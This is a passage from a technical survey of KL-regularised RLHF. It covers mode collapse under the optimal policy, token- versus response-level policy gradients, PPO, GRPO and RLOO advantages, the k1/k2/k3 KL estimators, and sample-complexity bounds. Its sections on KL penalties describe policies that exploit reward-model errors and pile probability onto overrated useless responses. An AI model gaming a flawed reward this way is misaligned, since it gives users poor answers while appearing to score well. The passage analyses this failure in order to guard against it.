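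If the reference policy gives every response some probability, so does π*, but the policy can still collapse in practice. In the toy problem at β = 0.1, response A has a probability of about 6 in 10 trillion, so it will almost never be sampled. Rafailov and colleagues wrote in the DPO paper that the KL penalty maintains diversity and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a corollary of every response having positive probability under π*, but that condition is too weak to prevent collapse in practice.

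GX-Chen and colleagues take the opposite position, that the objective itself often specifies a policy with little diversity, so optimising it perfectly would produce such a policy. They start from the ratio formula. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and β = 0.001, a setting they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring response about 10⁴³ times as likely. This ratio depends on the scale of the rewards. The same β would be a strong penalty if rewards differed by only 0.0001, but it is a very weak one for rewards between 0 and 1, where a reward model's scores for two good answers will often differ by more than 0.1 for no important reason.

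*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising expected reward, and argues that the penalty only counteracts it. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the policy's probability for that outcome, which makes the optimal probabilities proportional to the rewards. The algebra of π* is compatible with both accounts. The penalty preserves more variety than having no penalty, and how much more depends on β relative to the reward gaps. In the toy problem, most of the variety survives at β = 5 and little at β = 0.5.

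A verifiable reward usually gives every correct answer a 1. When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential factor cancels, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference policy, whatever the value of β. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, π* approaches the reference policy with its wrong answers removed, which is the closest to the reference of all policies that give only correct answers. He regards this as a good target. With no penalty at all, however, every way of dividing the probability among correct answers scores the same, including giving it all to one.

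GX-Chen and colleagues consider this a defect, because a correct answer that was rare under the reference policy stays rare relative to a common one. They define a diverse policy as one that gives all high-reward responses high probability, which the reference policy itself did not do. To achieve this, they change the reward, giving every response above a quality threshold a bonus of β times the log of how many times rarer it is under the reference policy than a chosen good response. If the reference policy gives one correct answer nine times as often as another, the rarer one gets an extra β · log 9, which is only 0.022 at β = 0.01, and the two become equally likely at the optimum.

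### From the formula to a trained network

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a task with two right answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1.0 for each. Across several β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With the bonus, many runs gave both answers about equally often and were still correct.

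The result does not quite support the paper's title. By the paper's formula, the optimal policy for equal rewards keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that ratio was already extreme, a run that produces only 1s has failed to reach π*, and the objective is not the cause. Deriving the optimal policy doesn't guarantee that training will reach it, because the network shares its weights across all prompts and training uses only a sample of responses and noisy gradient estimates.

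Dymetman suggests that training can go wrong when the network can only approximate the filtered reference policy. In an example with five possible outputs, three of them correct, one candidate policy is right 93% of the time and preserves the reference policy's proportions among correct answers. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. Below β ≈ 0.064, the second candidate scores higher on the objective, because its extra five points of accuracy outweigh its larger KL penalty. Lowering β to get more correct answers can therefore favour a less varied policy, even though the unrestricted optimum would have kept the variety. This argument and its small example do not establish that the mechanism causes the collapse seen in large models.

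The other gap is that the derivation does not depend on where r came from, so π* is optimal for a mistaken reward in the same sense as for a correct one. The ratio formula shows that overrating a response by one point multiplies its odds relative to a correctly scored response by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

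## Tokens, whole responses and the policy gradient

The formula for π* assigns probabilities to whole responses, but the network generates one token at a time, and each training step changes token probabilities. The response-level and token-level formulations are equivalent if the model alone adds text, the reward arrives after the last token, and γ = 1. Under these conditions, an algorithm that gives every token in a response the same credit still computes the correct policy gradient on average.

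### When the two readings agree

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey, point out that once the prompt is fixed, all the randomness in an episode comes from the policy. The probability of a response is therefore the product of its token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y ∣ x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ ∣ sₜ)

Here sₜ is the prompt plus the tokens before yₜ. The sum includes the token that ends the response, so "Cyril" and "Cyril Ramaphosa" count as different responses.

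With a terminal reward and γ = 1, the return is r(x, y) whether each token or the whole response is treated as an action. A policy also gives each response the same probability in both cases, so its expected return is the same.

The penalty takes one more step. The log-ratio of a whole response, log(π(y ∣ x)/π_ref(y ∣ x)), is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. To average the term for token t, average first over yₜ with the earlier text held fixed, which gives the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, and then over the earlier text. Adding up the terms gives

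KL( π(· ∣ x) ‖ π_ref(· ∣ x) ) = E[ Σₜ KL( π(· ∣ sₜ) ‖ π_ref(· ∣ sₜ) ) ]

where the expectation is over text that π writes.

We can check this on the toy problem by writing A as the token u, and B and C as the token v followed by b or c. At β = 1, the optimal policy chooses v with probability 0.825, compared with 0.4 for the reference policy, so the divergence at the first choice is 0.381 nats. After v, it chooses c with probability 0.711, compared with 0.25, so the divergence there is 0.468 nats. The policy reaches the second choice 82.5% of the time, so the total is 0.381 + 0.825 × 0.468 ≈ 0.77 nats, the same as for whole responses.

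### The policy gradient

Let θ stand for the network's weights. Training needs the gradient of the expected reward with respect to θ, but the reward model only returns a score for finished text, and sampling a token is not an operation one can differentiate. The usual way round this is to differentiate the probabilities instead. For a single prompt,

∇E[ r(y) ] = Σ_y r(y) · ∇π(y)

= Σ_y π(y) · r(y) · ∇log π(y)

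= E[ r(y) · ∇log π(y) ]

The second line uses the identity ∇log π = ∇π/π. The last line is an average over responses from the policy, so we can estimate it by sampling responses, scoring them and averaging. Moving the weights in the direction ∇log π(y) makes y more probable. Statisticians call this gradient the score function, which is unrelated to the reward model's score.

Lambert derives the same result for general trajectories. The log-probability of a trajectory is a sum of terms for the starting state, the policy and the transitions. Only the policy terms depend on θ, so the others have zero gradient. An agent can therefore learn to run a thermostat without a formula for how the room heats up.

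One can subtract any number b from the reward without changing the average gradient, as long as b does not depend on the response:

E[ b · ∇log π(y) ] = b · Σ_y ∇π(y) = b · ∇1 = 0

Such a number is called a baseline and is used to reduce noise. Suppose the toy policy has one adjustable logit for each response (a number whose exponential is proportional to the response's probability) and starts at the reference policy. The exact gradient of the expected reward is −0.36 for A's logit, 0.12 for B's and 0.24 for C's. An estimate of C's gradient from a single sampled response has a variance of 0.67 without a baseline and 0.41 with a baseline of 0.6, the average reward. The improvement is modest because the rewards are near zero. If every reward were 10 points higher, the variance would be 14.6 without a baseline but still 0.41 with a baseline of 10.6.

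### Equal credit for every token

The response-level gradient can be written token by token:

r(x, y) · ∇log π(y ∣ x) = Σₜ r(x, y) · ∇log π(yₜ ∣ sₜ)

The token-level derivation multiplies each ∇log π(yₜ ∣ sₜ) by the return from token t onwards, since a token cannot affect earlier rewards. With a terminal reward and no discount, that return is r(x, y) at every position. The token-level and whole-response estimators therefore agree on every sampled response, not just on average.

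A comma in the South Africa answer gets as much credit as the name "Cyril Ramaphosa", but over many responses each token's credit averages to its Q-value. Under the reference policy, v leads to B three times in four and to C once in four. Its credit is 1 when B follows and 3 when C follows, so it averages 1.5, which is its Q-value. If every possible token at some position leads to the same expected reward, the baseline identity implies that the average update there is zero. Equal credit is therefore unbiased, but it can take many samples for the updates to irrelevant tokens to cancel.

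A baseline may also depend on the text so far. With the expected return V(sₜ) as the baseline, the advantage of v is 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 and the advantage of c after v is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. If both tokens of response C instead get equal credit, with a single baseline of 0.6, each has an advantage of 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. Both methods give the same average gradient, so the reason to estimate V(sₜ) is to reduce noise in the gradient estimate.

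### What REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO change

REINFORCE (1992) is the plain policy-gradient estimator with a baseline. In the leave-one-out version (RLOO), the model generates K responses to a prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the other K − 1. Because this baseline excludes the response's own reward, the estimator remains unbiased. Every token in a response gets the same advantage.

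Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adds a critic, a trained network that estimates V(sₜ), so that tokens in the same response can have different advantages. The simplest estimate is

Âₜ = rₜ + γ · V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The critic is usually another large language model. As Lambert notes, PPO then needs four models: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the critic.

PPO also takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses to get more use out of it. After the first step, the policy in training is no longer the policy π_old that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the ratio wₜ = π(yₜ ∣ sₜ)/π_old(yₜ ∣ sₜ), and maximises

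min( wₜ · Âₜ, clip(wₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Âₜ )

If ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage contributes no gradient once its probability rises above 1.2 times what it was at sampling, and a token with a negative advantage contributes none once its probability falls below 0.8 times. On the first step on each batch, every ratio is 1 and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient, so clipping has no effect in a run that uses each batch for only one step.

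Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic but keeps PPO's clipped ratios. In the description by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, it samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes the advantages from their relative rewards. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, a different team from the Liu, Shi and Sun of the statistical survey, write out the rule: subtract the group's mean reward and divide by its standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing. For four responses with rewards 0, 0, 1 and 3, the advantages are:

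| Reward | Leave-one-out | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.33 | −1 | −0.82 |
| 0 | −1.33 | −1 | −0.82 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 2 | 1.63 |

The Dr. GRPO column is always (K − 1)/K times the leave-one-out column, which is equivalent to using a slightly smaller learning rate. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect because the standard deviation differs between prompts. Rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.53 produce the same GRPO column as 0, 0, 1 and 3, even though the responses in the first set are nearly equal in quality. GRPO therefore gives more weight than plain REINFORCE to prompts whose rewards barely vary.

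GRPO also averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. On the first step, this makes the contribution of a response

(Â/|y|) · ∇log π(y ∣ x)

where |y| is its length in tokens. We can still treat the response as one action, but its advantage is now Â/|y|. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in an answer of 100 tokens and −0.001 in one of 1,000. Correct answers get a stronger push when they are short and wrong answers a weaker one when they are long, which is not something the original reward asked for. One can avoid this by dividing by a number that is the same for all responses, such as the total number of tokens in the batch.

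### Where the readings part

The equivalence breaks down in several common situations. Some of them change the objective, and others only change the gradient estimate.

- A discount below 1 changes the objective on the token-level reading only. At γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of 500 tokens reaches the first token at 0.7% of its value.

- Tools and users may add text partway through. A model with a search engine writes a query, reads the results and carries on writing, so the probability of the transcript also depends on the search engine. The policy gradient remains correct because the search engine's terms vanish on differentiation, and they also cancel from the KL divergence. But this requires summing only over tokens that the model wrote. If the program forgets to exclude the search results, it trains the model to write search results. The formula for π* also no longer applies to the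 whole transcript, because it would raise the probability of lucky search results, which the model cannot control.

- A reward may arrive for part of the text, such as each step of a proof. If γ = 1, the sum of these rewards can still serve as one response-level reward, and the objective is unchanged. However, a token in the third step did nothing to earn the reward for the first. The token-level estimator leaves that reward out of its return, which removes some noise.

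- Responses may hit a length limit. A response-level algorithm then has to score unfinished text, and a score of 0 for a missing answer amounts to a penalty on length. A token-level algorithm can instead use the critic's estimate of the reward that would have followed.

- The critic may be wrong. Suppose it values the state after v at 0.5 instead of 1.5. As a baseline for the next token, this error adds noise but no bias. PPO's one-step estimate for v, however, is now 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 instead of 0.9, so training makes v less probable although it leads to the two better responses.

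- Clipping each token is not the same as clipping the response. If each of 500 tokens becomes 1% more probable, every ratio is well inside the limits, yet the response as a whole is about 145 times as probable. Conversely, clipping can stop the update for one token whose probability rose by half while the response's total probability hardly moved. Liu and colleagues recommend computing one ratio for the whole response, because they consider token-level clipping often too conservative.

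### The KL term in the reward or in the loss

The algorithms also put the KL penalty in different places. In Lambert's account, PPO subtracts β times each token's log-ratio from that token's reward before computing advantages. RLOO adds up the log-ratios and subtracts β times the sum from the response's reward. GRPO instead adds a separate KL term to the loss, the function that the software differentiates.

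With PPO's penalty, tokens before the last one also receive nonzero rewards, so the return differs slightly from token to token. The return at token t contains the final score and the penalties from t onwards. RLOO also includes the penalties from before t. Token t could not have affected these, so they add noise to the gradient without changing its average.

The effect of where the KL penalty is placed also depends on normalisation. GRPO divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation but doesn't divide the KL penalty, so the effective penalty coefficient is β times that standard deviation. If half the answers to a prompt score 1 and half score 0, the effective coefficient is β/2. For learned rewards with a standard deviation of 0.01, it is β/100. Liu and colleagues recommend combining the reward and the penalty before normalising, which keeps the trade-off that β was meant to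 set.

The more serious complication is that putting the same formula in the reward or in the loss produces different gradients. Suppose k(y) is a quantity whose average over the policy's responses equals the KL divergence. The average depends on θ in two ways, through which responses the policy writes and through the value of k for each response. By the product rule,

∇E[ k(y) ] = E[ k(y) · ∇log π(y) ] + E[ ∇k(y) ]

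If k is in the reward, the software treats it as a fixed number and computes only the first term. If k is in the loss, the software differentiates through it and computes only the second term. In general, neither term alone is the full gradient.

### Three estimators

Most implementations use one of three formulas from a blog post by John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper. With δ = π_ref/π, they are

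k1 = −log δ

k2 = ½ · (log δ)²

k3 = δ − 1 − log δ

The first is the plain log-ratio. It is correct on average but noisy, and it is negative for any response that has become less probable than under the reference policy. k3 adds the term δ − 1, which averages zero and tends to cancel some of the noise. For the optimal toy policy at β = 1, the values are:

| Response | Probability | δ | k1 | k2 | k3 |
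|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.175 | 3.42 | −1.23 | 0.76 | 1.19 |
| B | 0.238 | 1.26 | −0.23 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.587 | 0.17 | 1.77 | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Average | | | 0.77 | 1.06 | 0.77 |
| Standard deviation | | | 1.24 | 0.65 | 0.42 |

The true divergence is 0.77. Of the three estimators, k3 measures it best here because it has the right average and about a third of the spread of k1. Liu and colleagues show that k3 does not always have this advantage. Its δ − 1 term averages zero only if the policy can produce everything the reference can. If the policy is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the reference is uniform from 0 to 2, the divergence is log 2 ≈ 0.69, but k3 averages only 0.19. The variance of k3 can also be infinite.

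A good estimate of the divergence may still give a poor gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what each formula does as a loss, and Liu and colleagues later put both placements into one framework. For whole responses sampled from the current policy, every version has the form c · ∇log π(y), so only the coefficient c differs:

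| Use | Coefficient c | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | −log δ | gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref) |
| k1 as a loss | 1 | zero |
| k2 as a loss | −log δ | gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref) |
| k3 as a loss | 1 − δ | gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π) |
| k3 in the reward | δ − 1 − log δ | the first gradient in this column minus the one for k3 as a loss |

Substituting k1 into the product rule gives the true gradient as a sum of two terms. The second is E[∇log π], because π_ref does not depend on θ, and it is zero by the baseline identity. The true gradient is therefore the first term, E[−log δ · ∇log π], which is what k1 in the reward computes.

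The same calculation shows why k1 fails as a loss, even though it is an unbiased estimate of the divergence. Automatic differentiation keeps only the term that averages to zero, and the reference policy does not appear in that term. The penalty therefore only adds noise to the gradient.

Differentiating k2 gives log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π by the chain rule, and this is the correct gradient even though k2 has the wrong average. Tang and Munos showed that k2 as a loss gives the right gradient. Four months later, Liu and colleagues posted a paper that presents it as a new finding that k1 in the reward matches k2 as a loss.

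Differentiating k3 gives (1 − δ) · ∇log π. Near δ = 1, −log δ is approximately 1 − δ, so Liu and colleagues describe k3 as a loss as a first-order approximation to the correct penalty. The approximation gets worse as the two policies move apart:

| δ = π_ref/π | Correct coefficient, −log δ | k3 as a loss, 1 − δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.69 | −1 |
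| 100 | −4.6 | −99 |

At δ = 0.01, a response is 100 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. The correct penalty keeps growing as this factor rises, but the coefficient for k3 never exceeds 1. The k3 loss is therefore too weak against a policy that exploits errors in the reward model, because such a policy makes favoured responses far more probable than they were. If a response has instead become 100 times less probable, the policy seldom samples it, but the k3 loss causes a very large update when it does.

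Tang and Munos describe the same gradient exactly. Averaging δ · ∇log π over the policy's responses is the same as averaging ∇log π over the reference's responses, so using k3 as a loss follows the gradient of the forward penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π). It therefore leads to the optimum for that penalty, which differs from π*. In their simulations with 100 possible responses, training with k3 as a loss converged to this forward optimum.

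They consider this a bug and argue that the effect is accidental. If the term δ − 1 in k3 is multiplied by any constant λ, the average is still the KL divergence, because δ − 1 averages zero. But used as a loss, the new formula gives λ times the gradient of the forward penalty, so the strength of the regularisation depends on a constant that has no effect on the quantity being estimated. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, treat forward and reverse penalties as legitimate design choices, each needing its own loss. A laboratory can choose the forward penalty, but it should then not expect the optimum that the standard formula describes.

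Putting k3 in the reward is worse. At δ = 100 the coefficient is about 94, and a positive coefficient in the penalty makes the response less probable. The response is already 100 times less probable than under the reference policy, so the penalty moves the policy further from the reference.

### Stale samples and single tokens

Zhang and colleagues found another problem in GRPO's KL term. When an older policy has written the responses, the term should carry the ratio w = π/π_old, just as the reward term does, but GRPO omits it. They correct this by multiplying k3 by w. The correction also repairs the gradient when the samples are fresh, as long as the software differentiates through w. At w = 1, the derivative of w · k3 is

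k3 · ∇log π + (1 − δ) · ∇log π = −log δ · ∇log π

which is the correct coefficient. Differentiating w supplies the first term of the product rule, which k3 as a loss leaves out.

Liu and colleagues instead apply PPO's ratio and clipping to the coefficient c. This accounts for the age of the samples, but the penalty is still an approximation if c is 1 − δ. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. Since only the gradient changes the weights, the k3 value affects only the number that the training program reports.

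Liu and colleagues state in a footnote that they treat the whole response as one action. Most software instead computes k2 or k3 for each token and adds up the losses. Tang and Munos show that differentiating this sum gives at best part of the gradient of the KL divergence, because a token also affects the divergence at later tokens. With k2, the token-level loss multiplies ∇log π(yₜ ∣ sₜ) by the log-ratio of token t alone, when it should use the sum of the log-ratios from token t to the end of the response.

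In the toy problem, choosing v leads to a second choice with a divergence of 0.468 nats, while choosing u ends the response and adds no further divergence. At the optimal policy for β = 1, the full gradient of the divergence with respect to v's logit is 0.35. The token-level k2 loss gives only 0.28, because it ignores how choosing v affects the later divergence. The equivalence between k1 in the reward and k2 as a loss therefore holds for whole responses but not for this common implementation. With k3, the summed token losses do not give even part of the gradient of a response-level divergence, since the forward KL would require text generated by the reference policy.

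### What happens in training

On fresh samples, using k1 as a loss should add some noise but otherwise have the same effect as no penalty. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems with β = 0.5 and found its training curves almost indistinguishable from those of a run without a penalty. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, however, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that training became unstable with Qwen2.5-7B at some values of β, and with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three of the four values they tried.

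The noise can explain both outcomes, since its effect depends on its size. Reusing samples could make the problem worse. If an older policy wrote the responses, the gradient of k1 no longer averages to zero, and lowering log π on those responses pushes the policy away from the older one. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective (2025)* tested both k1 and k2 as losses on diffusion language models, which refine a whole text instead of writing it from left to right. With k1, the estimated divergence fell far below zero, although a true divergence is never negative. With k2, training was stable.

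Shah and colleagues also tested k3 in the reward, and it led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried. One would expect this from a penalty that makes rare responses even rarer.

The evidence on k3 as a loss is less clear. Liu and colleagues found that k2 kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did at the same β, and that its rewards varied less. Shah and colleagues found that k3 was stable as a loss, but that k1 in the reward gave better final accuracy. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative gain from k1 was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science, so it is hard to argue that the correct gradient mainly helps models generalise to new subjects.

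These comparisons hold β fixed, but a given β restrains the policy by different amounts under the two losses, because 1 − δ is never larger than −log δ. Some of the measured differences could come from this. Shah and colleagues found that lower values of β gave higher accuracy, and on a code-reasoning task the run with no KL penalty did best. They also measured entropy and the forward KL divergence during training, and concluded that neither directly explained why putting k1 in the reward worked better.

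Tang and Munos compared the reward at equal distances from the reference policy, which is a fairer test. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, using k3 as a loss gave a similar curve to using the correct token-level gradient. They suggest the policy stayed close enough to the reference for the forward and reverse divergences to be nearly equal.

The choice mattered much more when the 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, with no reward and a large initial divergence. The token-level k3 loss barely reduced KL(π ‖ π_ref), while the correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily. Accounting for each token's effect on later tokens reduced it faster still.

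## Theorems on how much feedback the bandit formulation needs

Even an exact gradient leads to the wrong policy if the reward is wrong, and the reward in RLHF comes from a limited number of human judgements. A sample-complexity theorem gives a number of judgements, either comparisons or numerical scores, that is enough for the learned policy π̂ to come within ε of the optimum:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε

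The guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, such as 95%, because labels are noisy and an unlucky batch can make any algorithm fail. A lower bound gives a minimum number of labels that every algorithm needs on the hardest problems in some class.

In most of these theorems J is the KL-regularised objective, so the gap equals β · KL(π̂ ‖ π*). At β = 0.1, a policy within 0.01 of the optimum is within 0.1 nats of π*. A small gap doesn't guarantee a high reward. In the toy problem at β = 5, the untrained reference policy is 0.09 below the optimum, so it meets the requirement for ε = 0.1 without any labels. Its average reward is 0.6, while the best response has a reward of 3.

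The theorems also assume that a reward r explains labellers' choices, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, and they measure success by that same r, so they cannot show that people get what they want. For example, when Ziegler and colleagues' labellers preferred copied sentences, the reward that best explained their choices favoured copying, and more comparisons would have brought the policy closer to the optimum for that reward.

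### Realisability and coverage

Nearly all the theorems assume realisability, meaning that the true reward is one of the functions the reward model can represent. A richer class of functions needs more data, and the bounds depend on log N, where N is the number of functions in the class, or of representatives that approximate all the others. For a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response, log N grows roughly in proportion to d.

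The other recurring quantity is the coverage coefficient, which measures how well the data cover the responses that matter. One version is the largest ratio π(y ∣ x)/π_ref(y ∣ x) over the policies under consideration. In the toy problem, "always C" has a ratio of 10. If the best answer to a prompt is instead an unusual proof that π_ref gives once in a million samples, a policy that always gives this proof has a ratio of a million. 10,000 comparisons between answers from π_ref would have only a 2% chance of including the proof.

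The probability ratios between the trained and initial models can be very large in practice. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) note in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that the KL divergence from the initial model could exceed 25 nats in Anthropic's early RLHF work. An average log-ratio of 25 corresponds to responses about 70 billion times as probable under the trained model as under the initial one.

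A less demanding condition compares reward functions instead of policies. For each pair of candidate rewards, it divides their largest squared disagreement on any response by their average squared disagreement on responses from π_ref. D² is the largest such ratio over all pairs. If D² is small, reward models that agree on common responses must also agree on rare ones. For example, if the reward depends only on correctness and politeness, labels on ordinary answers can be enough to learn both weights, and the reward model can then score the unusual proof although no labeller has seen it. This works only if no other feature affects the reward.

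### Why offline data call for pessimism

In the offline setting, the laboratory has a fixed set of comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a linear reward fitted by maximum likelihood, the usual method for reward models. Their objective has no KL term, and their greedy policy always gives the response with the highest estimated reward. They construct an example with four responses in which this policy falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons the laboratory has.

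For example, suppose a bad response appears in only one comparison, against a response whose true reward is 1 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the labeller picks the bad response 27% of the time. If that happens, maximum likelihood gives the bad response the highest score that the class allows, and the greedy policy chooses it. Thousands of comparisons between other responses would not correct the error.

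Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism, which means valuing each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data. A response that won a single lucky comparison then scores badly because its reward is uncertain. The pessimistic policy's error after n comparisons is of order √(d/n) multiplied by a coverage factor, and a lower bound has the same order. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about d/ε² comparisons. The result requires the data to cover the features of the best policy, but not those of every policy.

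The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. This factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which labellers prefer a response that is 5 points better 99.3% of the time and one that is 6 points better 99.8% of the time. It therefore takes many comparisons to tell these gaps apart.

Xiong and colleagues apply pessimism to the KL-regularised objective in two ways. The first subtracts a single uncertainty term for the whole policy, measured relative to the reference policy. Its guarantee implies that, with high probability, the trained policy scores no worse than the reference policy on the objective, even if the data cover almost nothing. The second subtracts an uncertainty term from each response's reward. Its bound is weaker, but it works with ordinary PPO, and in DPO it only adds a margin to the loss for each pair. Nobody has a reliable formula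 for the uncertainty for neural networks. One common substitute is to train five reward models and subtract the variance of their scores.

### Where the KL penalty is too weak

Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a justification for OpenAI's KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy near the data. But the penalty differs from pessimism because it ignores how uncertain the reward is, and it can be too small to keep the policy there.

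Suppose π_ref gives a useless response once in a million samples and the reward model overrates it by 5 points. The root-mean-square error on responses from π_ref is only 0.005, so the reward model looks very accurate. A policy that gives this response 10% of the time has a KL divergence from π_ref of about 1.06 nats. The overrating adds 0.5 to the policy's estimated reward, while the KL penalty at β = 0.1 subtracts only 0.11.

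The χ² divergence reacts much more strongly to such a policy:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1

In this example it is about 10,000. It is also the right quantity for controlling reward error. Writing Δ for the estimated reward minus the true reward, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[ |Δ| ] ≤ √( 1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref) ) · √( E_ref[ Δ² ] )

The last factor is the error measurable on data from π_ref, and the first is how much the policy can magnify that error. Here the right-hand side is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5, which equals the policy's actual error.

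Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, therefore add a χ² term to the KL penalty. With z = π(y)/π_ref(y), the optimum satisfies β · (z + log z) = r(y) − c, where c is the same for all responses to a prompt. When z is large, it grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. If all other responses have equal rewards and β = 0.1, overestimating the reward of the useless response by 5 points makes it about 47 times as likely as under π_ref, but it is still very rare. Under the KL penalty alone, its odds grow by a factor of e⁵⁰, and the policy produces almost nothing else.

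The change to DPO takes one line. The resulting guarantee depends on how well the data cover a single good policy, and it requires a policy class that contains the new optimum. The drawback is that the χ² term limits the probability of rare responses with high scores equally, whether or not those scores are correct.

### From 1/ε² to 1/ε

Early analyses of the KL-regularised bandit required a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε², the same rate as without the KL penalty. They bounded the loss by the average error of the reward model, which shrinks like 1/√n with n comparisons. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) showed that the loss depends on the square of that error, which shrinks like 1/n.

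The reason is curvature. Without a penalty, a small error in the reward can switch the optimal policy from one response to another. The KL term turns the objective into a rounded hill, and near the top of such a hill a small step sideways costs only about the square of its length. For small errors,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≈ Var(Δ)/(2β)

where the variance is over responses from π*. In the toy problem at β = 1, overrating B by 0.2 costs 0.0039 on the objective, and overrating it by 0.1 costs 0.0009. Halving the error reduces the loss to about a quarter.

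Zhao and colleagues collect data in two stages. They first compare pairs of responses from π_ref and fit a reward model, using enough comparisons to bring its error below β on every response. Errors of that size can change a response's probability by only a bounded factor, so the policy for this reward already gives the responses that π* gives, at roughly similar rates. They then collect comparisons between responses from this intermediate policy and refit the reward to all the data. Their paper writes η for 1/β and has η²D² and η/ε in its bound. In terms of β, the number of comparisons is of order

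e^B · log N · ( D²/β² + 1/(βε) )

where B is the largest possible reward. If the first term is small, going from ε = 0.01 to ε = 0.001 takes ten times as many comparisons, where the older bound required a hundred times as many.

The lower bound is the smaller of log N/(βε) and log N/ε², for ε below 1/256 and β below 1/4. The faster rate therefore applies only when ε < β, when π̂ is already within one nat of π*. The upper bound requires an even smaller ε, because the term with D² dominates until ε falls below β/D². For a linear reward, D² can be of order d, the number of features, if π_ref is well chosen. The statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun lists 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. With D² = 4,096 and β = 0.1, the 1/ε term dominates only when ε is below about 0.00002. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining what the penalty does than for predicting how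 many labels are needed.

Zhao and colleagues describe their upper and lower bounds as matching, and the two do agree in β, ε and log N when ε is small enough. But *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists the upper bound as having no tight lower bound in its original setting. The result assumes realisability, a finite D, and that the optimal policy can be computed exactly for any estimated reward. PPO can only approximate that policy.

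### When the best response is rare

A small β limits how much reward a near-optimal policy loses by staying close to π_ref. If y is the best response to a prompt, a policy within ε of the optimum on J earns at most ε + β · log(1/π_ref(y)) less than one that always gives y. For the one-in-a-million proof and β = 0.01, the loss is at most ε + 0.14, but the learner must first find the proof, which is difficult.

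In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove that online DPO can explore too little even with one prompt and two responses. Online DPO repeatedly fits a policy to the comparisons so far, then collects a label on two of that policy's responses. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy in the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds is at least 1/8 below the optimum. This is about 6 rounds at β = 0.05, 130,000 at β = 0.01 and 10⁵⁴ at β = 0.001. The better response is so rare that the policy may never give it, in which case no label can show that it is better.

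Their algorithm, XPO, compares a response from the current policy with one from π_ref, and adds a term to the DPO loss:

α · Σ log π(ỹ)

The sum runs over the responses ỹ that π_ref gave. Minimising it moves probability from these familiar responses to others that the data have not yet ruled out. This is a form of optimism, because the learner acts on a favourable guess about what it hasn't tried, and either the guess is right or the next label corrects it. Pessimism suits a fixed dataset because there are no new labels to correct a wrong guess.

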